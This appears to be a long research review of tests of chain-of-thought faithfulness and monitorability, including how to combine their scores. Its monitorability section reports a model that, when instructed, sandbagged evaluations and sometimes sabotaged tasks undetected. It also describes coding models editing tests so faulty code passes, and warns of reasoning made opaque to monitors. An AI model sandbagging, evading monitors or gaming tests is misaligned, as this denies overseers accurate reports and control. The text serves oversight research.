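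The same distinction affects how much to conclude from a failed hint test. A model can follow a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" without any reasoning, so it can use the hint without writing anything about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise feasibly answer. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

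For example, a prompt might give the answer as the remainder of a long division that the model cannot do without writing out the steps. A monitor can then see those steps. METR's result is evidence that written reasoning can be informative about complicated influences even in models that fail simple hint tests. It is less reassuring about simple influences, such as a tendency to agree with the user, which may not require written steps. Fewer influences will require them as models learn to do more without writing.

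Experimental evidence suggests that models rely less on their chain of thought when they can recall the answer. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Some subjects, such as world religions, mainly required knowledge, and others, such as algebra, mainly required reasoning. The researchers estimated the models' exposure to each language from the amount of text in a web corpus, which had about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and about 43,000 of Yoruba.

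Resck and colleagues replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured the probability of the original answer. On knowledge questions, this lowered the probability by more than about 1% for 4% of English answers and 35% of Yoruba answers. The drops were not significantly larger in languages with less text. On reasoning questions, the average effect hardly varied with the language. They suggest that the models can produce the answer from stored knowledge in English despite the mistake, but have less stored knowledge in Yoruba and must rely on the written reasoning.

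If so, a low score in English does not mean that a model's English reasoning is less honest. However, only 35% of the Yoruba attempts produced valid reasoning and an answer, compared with 97% in English. When Resck and colleagues kept only correct answers, the relationship on knowledge questions was half as strong and no longer statistically significant, so some of the effect may arise because wrong answers are easier to shift.

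Early Answering was the exception. On reasoning questions, it showed more reliance on the text in languages with more training data, and on knowledge questions it showed no significant trend. A researcher using only this test to compare languages would have missed the main finding. The contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions was most robust for Filler Tokens, which also doesn't need a helper model that can edit Yoruba. The evidence therefore favours using Filler Tokens to compare languages, with Adding Mistakes as a check.

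Researchers cannot use a model's confidence to identify which answers depended on its reasoning. Models relied much more on the reasoning text in languages where they were less confident (a correlation of −0.97 for Adding Mistakes on knowledge questions), but within a language, confidence and reliance were unrelated.

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in languages with little training data, where researchers have tested it least. That seems optimistic because most attempts in such a language produce no valid reasoning. Resck and colleagues themselves cite work in which reasoning in several languages almost never mentioned misleading hints.

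### Which kinds of model have researchers tested?

Researchers have run the corruption tests and CC-SHAP on small base models such as GPT-2, Pythia and the base versions of LLaMA 2. No faithfulness score for such a model means much unless the model clearly beats guessing and still does so when the answer options are shuffled. The Pythia results are good evidence for this.

Most of the evidence comes from instruction-tuned models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters that were not trained to reason at length. Researchers have tried every major test on these models, and both benchmarks of the tests rely mainly on them. Advice about a particular test is therefore most likely to hold for models of this kind.

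Most tests of reasoning models are hint tests. Zaman and Srivastava also ran Filler Tokens on Qwen-3-32B, and Macar and colleagues resampled individual sentences. Parcalabescu and Frank did not run CC-SHAP on a reasoning model, and Tutek and colleagues did not run FUR on one.

Planting mistakes, unlearning sentences and CC-SHAP would probably be less trustworthy on the long traces of reasoning models. A model may calculate a length of 30 cm, write "Wait", try another method and get 30 cm again. A mistake planted in the first attempt would then have little effect, and so would unlearning one of several sentences that make the same point. CC-SHAP would average over thousands of tokens, including those from abandoned attempts. No experiment has measured how serious these problems are. Resampling a sentence until its idea stays out of the later text accounts for the repetition, so it seems the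 better way to find which steps matter in a long trace.

Reasoning models also tend to do better on hint tests. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, scored 81.7% on the professor cue, compared with 43.9% for the larger, instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 72B. In 67% to 76% of all cases, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue, and many did not mention the cue. Ordinary hint tests leave these cases out, which seems reasonable because a model that ignored a cue has little to disclose.

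### Access and cost

Early Answering requires the ability to put shortened reasoning back into the model's context, and its finer-grained versions also need the probabilities of the answer options. CC-SHAP needs output probabilities for many masked versions of the prompt. FUR needs the weights. *Investigating the Interplay* gives average times per explanation on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

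| Test | Time per explanation | Time for 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.042 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Early Answering (one cut) | 0.043 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Adding Mistakes | 3.88 seconds | 65 minutes |
| Paraphrasing | 5.42 seconds | 90 minutes |
| CC-SHAP | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| FUR | 20 minutes | 14 days |

These differences in speed affect how precise a result can be. With 100 explanations, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. FUR would take 33 hours to reach even that precision, while Early Answering would take about four seconds. FUR's running time also grows with the number of steps. If five steps take 20 minutes, a trace with 200 steps would take more than 13 hours.

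The causal score that Wang and colleagues calculate from a model's internal features takes about 15 seconds on a smaller processor. It is a practical alternative to FUR only for models that already have a suitable sparse autoencoder.

When a model shows only a summary of its reasoning, as many current commercial models do, only the developer can cut the full reasoning short, insert a mistake into it or trace which parts of the prompt influenced it, and outsiders can't check the results. Outsiders can still plant a hint and read the summary, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, either the model or the summariser may have left it out. A mention is better evidence, because a summariser is unlikely to invent one. This argument is untested, though Young found that hint-related words were far rarer in final answers than in full reasoning, which shows how easily a shorter text can lose them.

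### Is monitorability a better target?

A chain of thought is monitorable if a human or automated reader can use it to tell whether the model is doing something wrong. Suppose a coding model writes down its plan to edit its tests so that faulty code passes, along with some invented reasons for doing so. A monitor can catch the cheating even though part of the account is false. A chain of thought could also be accurate in every detail but written in a shorthand that no monitor understands, which would make it faithful but unmonitorable.

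OpenAI researchers proposed a set of monitorability evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the datasets. The suite has three parts:

- Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that this affected the answer.
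- Process evaluations use problems with only a few known solutions and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the text.
- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result reveals misbehaviour and check whether the monitor detects it.

Their metric multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (TPR) by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone (TNR):

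g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

The best argument for this target is that people who oversee a model mostly want to know what it is doing, and actions are easier to check than hidden reasoning. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI relies on monitorability to catch misbehaviour. The requirement can also be narrower than faithfulness, since according to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the text has to reveal a harmful action only when the action required reasoning. METR's experiment suggests that models often meet this standard even when they fail simple hint tests.

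The main objection to monitorability is that measuring it still requires ground truth, and the labels can be wrong. One of OpenAI's outcome-property evaluations gives a model coding tasks with supposedly impossible limits and counts any solution that passes the tests as cheating. The LessWrong post *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a task with a 1,317-character reference solution and a 96-character limit, for which DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution within the limit. In other cases, the model treated an absurd limit as a typo and changed it. When the researchers stopped counting honest solutions and reasonable excuses as cheating, the score on the length tasks rose by about 17 percentage points.

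The score also depends on the monitor. A better monitor can raise it without any change in the model, and a weak one can make clear reasoning look unmonitorable. The hint evaluations also have a loophole. If a hint raises the rate of the suggested answer from 30% to 31%, it caused only about 1 in 31 of those answers, and a monitor gets a full score for detection by flagging that fraction of them. OpenAI filters out hints with such weak effects, but this leaves a different set of questions for each model, which makes the models hard to compare.

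GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows both the value and the limits of the target. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone does not explain the decline.

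Supporters of monitorability see this as the kind of warning a measure should give. A critic could reply that the warning came from cases OpenAI knew to test, and that a monitor's past success is weak evidence about a model that has learned to write for its monitor. Evidence that the answer depends on the chain of thought would give some reason to expect monitoring to keep working. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits METR's result. OpenAI still calls monitorability a core goal, but says researchers also need ways to audit models beyond their chains of thought.

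That need will grow if models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), several experts worry that other companies will extend the technique until the reasoning steps are completely opaque. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raised a similar concern about models that reason in internal states instead of words, and called it an open question how much monitorability is enough for safety.

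Monitorability is the better target for overseeing a model because it measures whether an overseer can detect harmful actions from the chain of thought. It cannot replace faithfulness when someone will rely on the explanation itself, such as a judge who is told why a defendant is likely to reoffend, because there is no harmful action to detect.

### Guidance by condition

A pass here means a result that suggests the chain of thought is faithful, such as a changed answer in Adding Mistakes or a mention of the hint in a hint test.

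| Condition | Most informative test | What a pass supports | What a fail supports | Main trap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs reasoning to answer | Adding Mistakes | The answer follows the written steps | The model ignored or repaired the mistake | Counting a repair as unfaithfulness | Some evidence, mostly from algebra |
| The model can answer a factual question without reasoning | FUR | The answer depends on knowledge stated in a step | Very little | Unlearning may damage related knowledge | Argument |
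| The question is whether a known influence is disclosed | Hint test with repeated sampling | The model disclosed this hint | The model left out this hint, if the hint caused the answer | Judge errors and chance switches | Evidence and logic |
| The question is whether the answer and explanation use the same input | CC-SHAP | Similar prompt tokens influenced both | Different prompt tokens influenced them | The score ignores what the explanation says | Argument, with weak evidence |
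| Comparing languages | Filler Tokens, checked with Adding Mistakes | The model relies on its text in that language | The model may be recalling the answer | Few valid responses in some languages | Evidence from four small models |
| Small base model near chance | None until it beats guessing with shuffled options | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Preference for one answer letter | Evidence |
| Long reasoning with backtracking | Repeated resampling of a step | The step influenced the answer | Other steps were enough | Repeated ideas hide a step's effect | Limited evidence |
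| Only a summary is visible | Hint test on the summary | The full reasoning probably mentioned the hint | The model or the summariser left it out | Treating the summary as the full text | Mostly argument |
| Watching for a specific kind of misbehaviour | Outcome-property evaluation | This monitor can detect this behaviour | The text, the monitor or the labels are inadequate | Counting honest solutions as cheating | Argument, with some evidence |

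## Can the scores be combined into one number?

A company that releases a new model every few months may not want to work through a table of tests and their pitfalls each time. A single faithfulness score would be easier to track across versions and compare with competitors' scores. The company could also base a rule on it, such as restricting any model that scores below 60.

Averaging several tests can also reduce noise. A pass rate near 50% from 100 explanations has a standard error of five percentage points. If four tests measured the same property with independent errors, the standard error of their average would be 2.5 points. A fixed formula would also stop developers from publishing only their most flattering result. LLaMA 2-7b's chains of thought passed between 1% and 58% of the time on e-SNLI, depending on the test, so a developer free to choose could report only the 58% and make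 the reasoning look mostly faithful.

Whether a composite delivers these benefits depends on what the scores have in common.

### One property or several ingredients

In a reflective measure, one underlying property causes all the scores, just as the temperature of a room causes the readings of several thermometers in it. When the room warms up, every reading rises. Each thermometer has its own small error, so the average is more accurate than a typical single reading. Removing one thermometer makes the average less precise but does not change what it measures.

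In a formative measure, the component scores and the way they are combined define the concept. For example, researchers often build an index of socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. These components need not correlate, since a pay rise doesn't change someone's education, and leaving one out changes what the index means. The weights are also part of the definition, so someone has to decide how much income should count the same as a year of schooling.

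A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k tests when one property causes all the scores and the tests are equally good:

reliability = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄).

Here r̄ is the average correlation between the tests. Early Answering, Adding Mistakes and Filler Tokens rank the 11 models in Parcalabescu and Frank's e-SNLI results similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The average of their scores would have a reliability of about 0.96. For Early Answering and CC-SHAP, the correlation is −0.25 and the formula gives −0.67, but a reliability can't be negative. The formula assumes that the scores have a common cause, and there is no evidence of one in these two sets of scores.

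A researcher could reply that faithfulness is formative, meaning that its components define it, so low correlations between them are not an objection. The sufficiency, completeness and necessity that Jia and colleagues require would be such components. But Jia and colleagues require all three, while an average lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. A researcher proposing a formative score would therefore need to justify both its weights and letting high scores offset low ones.

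### Do the tests converge?

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes how to check whether tests measure the same trait. Tests of one trait should agree even when they use different methods (convergent validity). They should also agree more closely with each other than with tests of other traits (discriminant validity). The second check is needed because a shared method can also produce agreement. For example, two questionnaires about different traits may correlate only because some people tick "yes" to everything.

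Early Answering and Adding Mistakes seem to converge, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.95 on the five tasks. But they share a method, since both edit the reasoning and count changed answers. CC-SHAP uses a different method, and its correlations with Early Answering range from −0.38 to 0.12. It seems likely that CC-SHAP measures a different property. If so, the low correlations don't show a fault in either test, but there is no reason to expect the average of the two to be more accurate than either test alone.

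Paraphrasing provides a check on discriminant validity because it uses the same method as the other corruption tests but is meant to detect a different property, information hidden in the wording. If we count the answers that change after a rewording instead of those that stay the same, this count has a correlation of 0.95 with Early Answering on e-SNLI. Adding Mistakes, which is meant to test the same property as Early Answering, has a correlation of only 0.88 with it. On causal judgement, both correlations are 0.95. On these two tasks, Early Answering therefore correlates at least as strongly with a test of a different property as with a test of the same property.

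Adding Mistakes has the higher correlation on the other three tasks. The gap is wide on disambiguation (0.85 against 0.47) and logical deduction (0.92 against 0.61), but narrow on ComVE. Some of the agreement between corruption tests may therefore reflect real dependence on the reasoning, but much of it probably reflects how readily a model changes its answer after any edit.

Different ways of scoring a single hint test should be the easiest to average, because they classify the same texts. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* compared a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a less strict automated pipeline that combines keyword patterns and a panel of language models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the pipeline found an acknowledgement of it in 97.3% of 2,034 texts and the judge in 53.9%. The pipeline alone found an acknowledgement in 883 texts, and the judge alone in two.

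In almost all of these disagreements, the pipeline accepts a text that the judge rejects, because a mere mention of the professor tends to be enough for the pipeline but not for the judge. Averaging would partly cancel random errors, but it can't cancel differences that are nearly all in the same direction. The average of the two rates, 75.6%, is neither the share of texts that mention the hint nor the share that treat it as a reason.

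### Two averages that mislead

The e-SNLI results show what happens when someone averages the tests anyway. These are the scores of six of the 11 models on two corruption tests:

| Model | Early Answering (%) | Paraphrasing (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b, chat version | 54 | 50 | 52 |
| LLaMA 2-7b | 53 | 47 | 50 |
| Falcon-7b | 1 | 99 | 50 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Falcon-40b | 1 | 88 | 44.5 |
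| Mistral-7B | 4 | 67 | 35.5 |

The Early Answering and Paraphrasing scores add up to between 89 and 105 for ten of the 11 models, so their averages are all close to 50. A model that changes its answers easily gains on Early Answering roughly what it loses on Paraphrasing. LLaMA 2-7b changes its answer about half the time when its reasoning is cut short and GPT-2 never does, yet both average exactly 50. The average therefore hides differences in Early Answering scores, which range from 0% to 54%. Only Mistral-7B has a clearly different average, because its answers rarely change after a cut but change a third of the time after a rewording.

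Early Answering and CC-SHAP don't cancel in this way, but they use different scales, so a researcher has to rescale them first. One common method sets the lowest score among the models to 0 and the highest to 1. On e-SNLI, Early Answering runs from 0% to 54% and CC-SHAP from −0.11 to 0.18:

| Model | Early Answering | Rescaled | CC-SHAP | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40b | 1% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
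| Falcon-40b, chat version | 46% | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.28 |

If w is the weight on Early Answering, each model's composite is

w × (rescaled Early Answering) + (1 − w) × (rescaled CC-SHAP).

The chat version scores 0.83 higher than the original model on Early Answering and 0.62 lower on CC-SHAP. If w is the weight on Early Answering and 1 − w is the weight on CC-SHAP, the two models tie when 0.83w = 0.62(1 − w), which gives w of about 0.43. With equal weights, the chat version scores higher, 0.56 to 0.46. With a weight of 0.40 on Early Answering, the original model scores higher, 0.55 to 0.51. Nothing in either test justifies preferring one of these weights to the other.

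How the scores are rescaled matters as much as how they are weighted. Parcalabescu and Frank rescale CC-SHAP so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 100. The two Falcon models then differ by only nine points on CC-SHAP, compared with 45 on Early Answering, so the chat version gets the higher combined score whenever Early Answering has more than 0.17 of the weight. Dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation across the 11 models instead raises that threshold to 0.48.

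Rescaling by the observed range also makes the result depend on models outside the comparison. The two Mistral models have the lowest and highest CC-SHAP scores. Without them, the weight at which the two Falcon models tie moves from 0.43 to 0.46. At a weight of 0.45, removing the Mistral models would put Falcon-40b ahead of its chat version, even though neither Falcon model's scores had changed.

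### Composites already in use

Even an ordinary hint-test result can combine several scores. The overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7% from *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* pools five kinds of hint and weights each by how often the models followed it. The hint about unauthorised access accounts for 31% of the cases, and the hint about the model's own earlier answer accounts for 6%. If all five hints counted equally, the rate would be 63.3%.

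These weights also differ from model to model. Suppose two models both acknowledge the professor hint 50% of the time and the unauthorised-access hint 80% of the time. If the professor hint makes up three quarters of the first model's cases but one quarter of the second's, their overall rates are 57.5% and 72.5%. The second model looks more faithful even though both acknowledge each hint at the same rate.

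Parcalabescu and Frank deliberately calculated a composite, the plain average of all the tests for each task, with CC-SHAP put on the same 0 to 100 scale as the others. On e-SNLI, the average covers eight scores, six for chains of thought and two for explanations written after the answer. The four corruption tests make up half of the average simply because there are four of them.

Their formula gives GPT-2 45.1 points on the published e-SNLI scores, which puts it fifth among the 11 models and ahead of the chat version of LLaMA 2-7b at 43.0. Its 100% on both Paraphrasing and the hint test made up for the three tests on which it scored zero. CC-SHAP was supposed to identify weak models like this one, but it has little effect on the average because its rescaled chain-of-thought scores run only from 44.5 to 59. That is about a quarter of the spread of Early Answering, which has the same nominal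 weight.

Parcalabescu and Frank also averaged the CC-SHAP scores and those from the other tests separately. CC-SHAP favoured the chat versions of the LLaMA models over the base versions, but the other tests did not consistently do so. Parcalabescu and Frank advise readers to interpret the overall ranking with caution because the tests are so different, and they had no ground truth to validate it against.

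**A score for trustworthiness.** Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, proposed a more elaborate composite for explanations of medical answers. It combines plausibility P with faithfulness F:

T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F)) = 2PF / (P + F).

The first version of the formula is the average of P and F minus a penalty for imbalance. It simplifies to their equally weighted harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number than a plain average is. P is the average of correctness, which measures similarity to an expert's explanation, and consistency, which measures how little that similarity varies when the model answers repeatedly or receives a reworded question.

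Shailya and colleagues define F as the average of three parts:

- The question-answer score is the share of questions, generated from the explanation, that the model judges answerable from it.
- Counterfactual stability measures whether the model switches its answer after reading an explanation rewritten to support the opposite one.
- Contextual faithfulness measures whether the model recognises that it lacks information once important words are missing.

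None of these parts establishes how the model reached its original answer. The question-answer score depends mostly on whether an explanation is clear and self-contained, and an invented derivation can be both. A model that habitually answers "unknown" can score higher on contextual faithfulness. Shailya and colleagues suspect that this habit helped Meditron, a medical model, score 0.589 on one of their two datasets.

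Including plausibility in the total can also reward a model for making its unfaithful explanations more convincing. Shailya and colleagues warn that a convincing but unreliable explanation can be more dangerous than none. Yet T rises whenever P rises and F stays the same, as long as F is above zero. With F at 0.24, increasing P from 0.63 to 0.79 raises T from 0.35 to 0.37, so the model counts as slightly more trustworthy. The harmonic mean keeps this increase small but does not penalize the model.

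Consistency barely distinguishes the models, since they all scored between 0.964 and 0.999. The scores are this close because the formula subtracts the variance of the similarity scores from 1. In one of the paper's examples, a model's first explanation has a similarity of 0.87 to the expert's, and its fifth is nonsense with a similarity of 0.32. A model that alternated evenly between these two would still have a consistency of about 0.93.

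The published numbers also don't match the stated definition of F. In 11 of 12 cases, they equal the average of counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness, with the question-answer score left out. A reader could not have found this discrepancy from the final scores alone. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, the general-purpose Llama 3 beats the medically trained MMed-Llama3 by 0.534 to 0.518, but with all three parts included, MMed-Llama3 would win by 0.549 to 0.520. This weakens the conclusion of Shailya and colleagues that general-purpose models do better than medically trained ones, although the general-purpose Gemma would still come first on that dataset.

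Their experiments compare six models but include no explanations whose faithfulness is known, so they do not show that a higher T, or even a higher F, goes with more faithful explanations.

In August 2026, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues reused the faithfulness half of LExT in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* to choose which explanations to include as examples in a prompt. They averaged all three parts with equal weights and acknowledge that this weighting is one reason the score is not definitive.

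Dhaini and colleagues also needed to label each explanation faithful or unfaithful. The composite has no natural cutoff, so they labeled the top quarter of explanations faithful, separately for each model and dataset. This kind of cutoff cannot show that one model is more faithful than another, because about a quarter of every model's explanations will pass. It would not help the company that wants to restrict models below a certain score.

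About half of these labels conflicted with the results of a second test, adapted from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*. This is surprising because the second test is nearly the same as counterfactual stability, one of the three parts of the composite. Both rewrite the explanation to support another answer and check whether the model switches answers.

The cutoff may cause much of the conflict. Suppose that 80% of explanations pass the second test and that counterfactual stability agrees with it every time. Only 25% can be in the top quarter, so at least 55% of the labels will still conflict. Dhaini and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that the two metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness, but the choice of where to split the composite could produce the same figure.

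The score's meaning in this study is doubtful for another reason. The example questions were ones the model had answered wrongly, and Dhaini and colleagues had it explain the correct answer instead of its own. Such an explanation cannot describe how the model reached its original answer, yet it seems to have received a faithfulness score like any other.

Selecting the highest-scoring explanations raised accuracy by an average of one percentage point compared with selecting them at random. The effect ranged from a gain of 35 points for Llama-70B on maths problems to a loss of six points for Llama-8B on questions about causal judgement. Even a large and consistent gain would show only that the explanations were useful as examples, since a good textbook derivation can help a model that never used that reasoning to reach its own answers.

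Monitorability measures also differ in their components. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* combines faithfulness and verbosity into one score, where verbosity is the extent to which the text lists the factors needed to solve the task. A chain of thought could list every fact in the question and still leave out a hint, so a middling score could result from either low faithfulness or low verbosity. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes legibility and coverage instead. If these were also combined into one score, the two papers' "monitorability" scores would measure different things.

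Tracking models over time does not require a composite score either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to disclose four indicators, two for the quality of the reasoning text (naturalness and faithfulness) and two for the effectiveness of monitoring (detection and uplift). A developer can plot all four on a graph and follow them almost as easily as a single score.

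### Rules other than averaging

An average lets a good result on one test cancel a bad result on another. Taking the lowest score prevents this. It suits cases where every test checks something essential, but it requires all the scores to be on a comparable scale.

The pass rates on e-SNLI are not comparable in this sense. If each model's score is its lowest pass rate on the hint test and the four corruption tests, the hint test alone determines the score for six of the 11 models, because it is the hardest to pass. Sampling error also biases the lowest pass rate downward. If a model's true pass rate is 50% on each of five tests, with independent standard errors of five points, its lowest result will average about 44%. Adding more such tests would lower that average further.

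A stricter rule counts an individual explanation as faithful only if it passes every test. This makes sense if each test checks a necessary condition and makes few mistakes. But if five tests each wrongly fail 20% of faithful explanations, independently of one another, only about 33% (0.8⁵) of faithful explanations will pass all five.

Some tests are designed in ways that make them nearly impossible to pass together. Nearly every explanation that passes Filler Tokens fails FUR, so an evaluation that required both would reject almost every explanation.

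**Ranking without weights.** Another option is to rank one model above another only when it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This requires no weights or common scale, only agreement that a higher score is better on each test. If each model does better on a different test, the two are left unranked.

For Early Answering and CC-SHAP on e-SNLI, this rule orders 25 of the 55 possible pairs of models. It does not order Falcon-40b against its chat version. No model beats the chat versions of LLaMA 2-13b, Mistral-7B or Falcon-7b on both tests, so these three lead, but the rule does not rank them against each other. The ordering is only partial, but it holds whatever weights someone gives the two tests.

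The number of pairs the rule can order falls quickly as tests are added. With Paraphrasing included, it orders only two of the 55 pairs. In one of them, the chat version of Falcon-7b ranks above LLaMA 2-7b partly because it leads by 54% to 53% on Early Answering, a difference far too small to trust with 100 examples. A more careful rule that ignored differences within the margin of error would order even fewer pairs.

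**Fitting a latent variable.** A statistical model can also estimate the weights from the correlations between tests. The simplest version assumes that each model i has a single hidden quantity θᵢ that influences its score on every test j:

xᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here x is the standardised score, λ is the test's loading (how strongly the hidden quantity affects the score) and ε is error. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

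On e-SNLI, Early Answering correlates at 0.88 with Adding Mistakes and at −0.95 with Paraphrasing, while Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing correlate at −0.93. These correlations imply loadings on a single factor of 0.95 for Early Answering, 0.93 for Adding Mistakes and −1.00 for Paraphrasing. CC-SHAP's loading, estimated from its correlation with Early Answering, would be about −0.26. These estimates are rough because they come from rank correlations across only 11 models from four families.

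The hidden quantity is probably not faithfulness, even though it looks well measured. A language model with a high value changes its answer after almost any edit, including a harmless rewording. The method finds whatever the scores have most in common, and the researcher has to decide what that is. The close fit doesn't show that it is faithfulness, because a factor model with three loadings can reproduce these three correlations exactly. Adding tests whose scores are unrelated to these would not help the method find faithfulness, since it would give them little weight.

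### When a composite would be justified

Averaging is reasonable when the scores are repeated measurements of the same thing. For example, averaging several runs of one test reduces sampling noise. The AOC for Early Answering already averages over cuts at different points in the reasoning. Early Answering and Filler Tokens might also form a useful composite of how much an answer depends on having the reasoning text at all, provided the model cannot answer the questions without reasoning. The Adding Mistakes test fits this composite less well, because Cox and colleagues found models that follow misleading reasoning but do not need their own reasoning.

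Such a composite would still need validation. The tests should agree on individual explanations as well as on how models rank, and their average should separate explanations known to be faithful from those known to be unfaithful better than the best single test does. No combination of faithfulness tests has yet met that standard.

A composite of different properties can also be justified when a particular decision supplies the weights. Someone who uses a chain-of-thought monitor can estimate the cost of missing a harmful action and the cost of a false alarm, then combine the two error rates accordingly. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm and 1% of actions are harmful, the expected cost per action is

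0.01 × 20 × (miss rate) + 0.99 × (false-alarm rate).

A monitor that misses 20% of harmful actions and flags 5% of harmless ones would score about 0.09 on this scale, where lower is better. One that misses 5% and flags 15% would score about 0.16, so the first is better for this user. If a miss were weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the second would be better, with a score of 0.20 compared with 0.25 for the first. People can still disagree about the weights, but they would be disagreeing about the consequences of errors.

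Nobody has a comparable estimate for the faithfulness tests. To choose between Falcon-40b and its chat version using a composite score, someone would have to decide what change in CC-SHAP matters as much as a ten-point gain on Early Answering. Neither score has a known relationship to the harm that an unfaithful explanation causes.

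## What would a validated battery of tests look like?

A battery is a fixed set of tests whose results a researcher reports separately and interprets by a rule stated in advance. The researcher doesn't have to decide what difference in CC-SHAP equals ten points on Early Answering, but still needs evidence of construct validity, meaning that each test measures what it is meant to measure. Evaluations of language models often lack such evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

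These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. The review also covered benchmarks for all kinds of abilities, not faithfulness in particular. But the checklist Bean and colleagues drew from it still applies to faithfulness tests, and several steps below follow it.

### From a claim to a set of tests

Designing the battery starts with stating the claim that its results are meant to support. Two claims specific enough to test are "On algebra problems that this model cannot solve without writing, its answers follow from its written steps" and "When a user's opinion changes this model's answer, the reasoning reveals it." "This model's chain of thought is faithful" is too vague to test.

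Bean and colleagues recommend defining the property precisely, measuring its components separately, and stating what the definition excludes, especially if people disagree about it. For the algebra claim, an answer the model recalls from memory would not count, even if a correct derivation comes before it.

The claim then determines which constructs to test. The algebra claim is about whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while the claim about opinions is about disclosure. The claim also determines which questions the tests should use. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam written for students without calculators, where the numbers keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will handle larger numbers. Similarly, if a model's answers depend strongly on its reasoning in hard algebra, that does not predict whether they will on science questions it can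 answer at once.

Each construct needs at least two tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several measurements of one construct should share a signal apart from their individual errors. A single test gives no way to separate the two. A second test helps most if it uses a different method, which a small extension of the one-factor model makes clear:

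xᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + μⱼmᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here θ is how much model i depends on its reasoning. The added quantity m is how readily the model changes its answer after any edit, and μ is its loading on test j. If θ, m and the errors are all unrelated, the covariance between two tests is

λ₁λ₂Var(θ) + μ₁μ₂Var(m).

Two tests that both edit the text can therefore agree closely because of m alone. If one of them does not react to m, its μ is zero, and any remaining agreement comes from θ.

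Lanham and colleagues took a step towards a battery in 2023 by using several tests, which they called "defense-in-depth". Two of the tests check for post-hoc reasoning, but both edit the text of the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava recommend reporting corruption tests and mediation analysis alongside hint tests, which would cover both dependence and disclosure. Their mediation analysis uses the model's own reasoning instead of a helper model's sentences, but it still changes the text. Where the weights are available, blocking the answer's access to the reasoning inside the model would be a more independent check.

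### Controls and a rule fixed in advance

A battery also needs controls, which are cases where the researcher already knows what the result should be:

- **A model that ignores its reasoning.** The researcher blocks the answer's access to the reasoning. A dependence test should then give a score near zero.
- **A model that must use its reasoning.** The researcher deletes the question before the model answers, leaving only the reasoning and the answer options. A dependence test should give a high score.
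- **Irrelevant edits.** A harmless rewording should rarely change the answer. If it often does, the researcher can't attribute changes after a planted mistake to the mistake.
- **Planted mentions.** The judge in a hint test should find acknowledgements that a person has added to the text, and should find none in reasoning the model wrote without a hint.

Both altered models are artificial, so a test that gets them right has met only a minimum requirement. A small model that has memorised some multiplication products and must calculate others in writing would be a harder and more realistic check. If a test gets a control wrong, the researcher should publish its result but not use it to support a claim.

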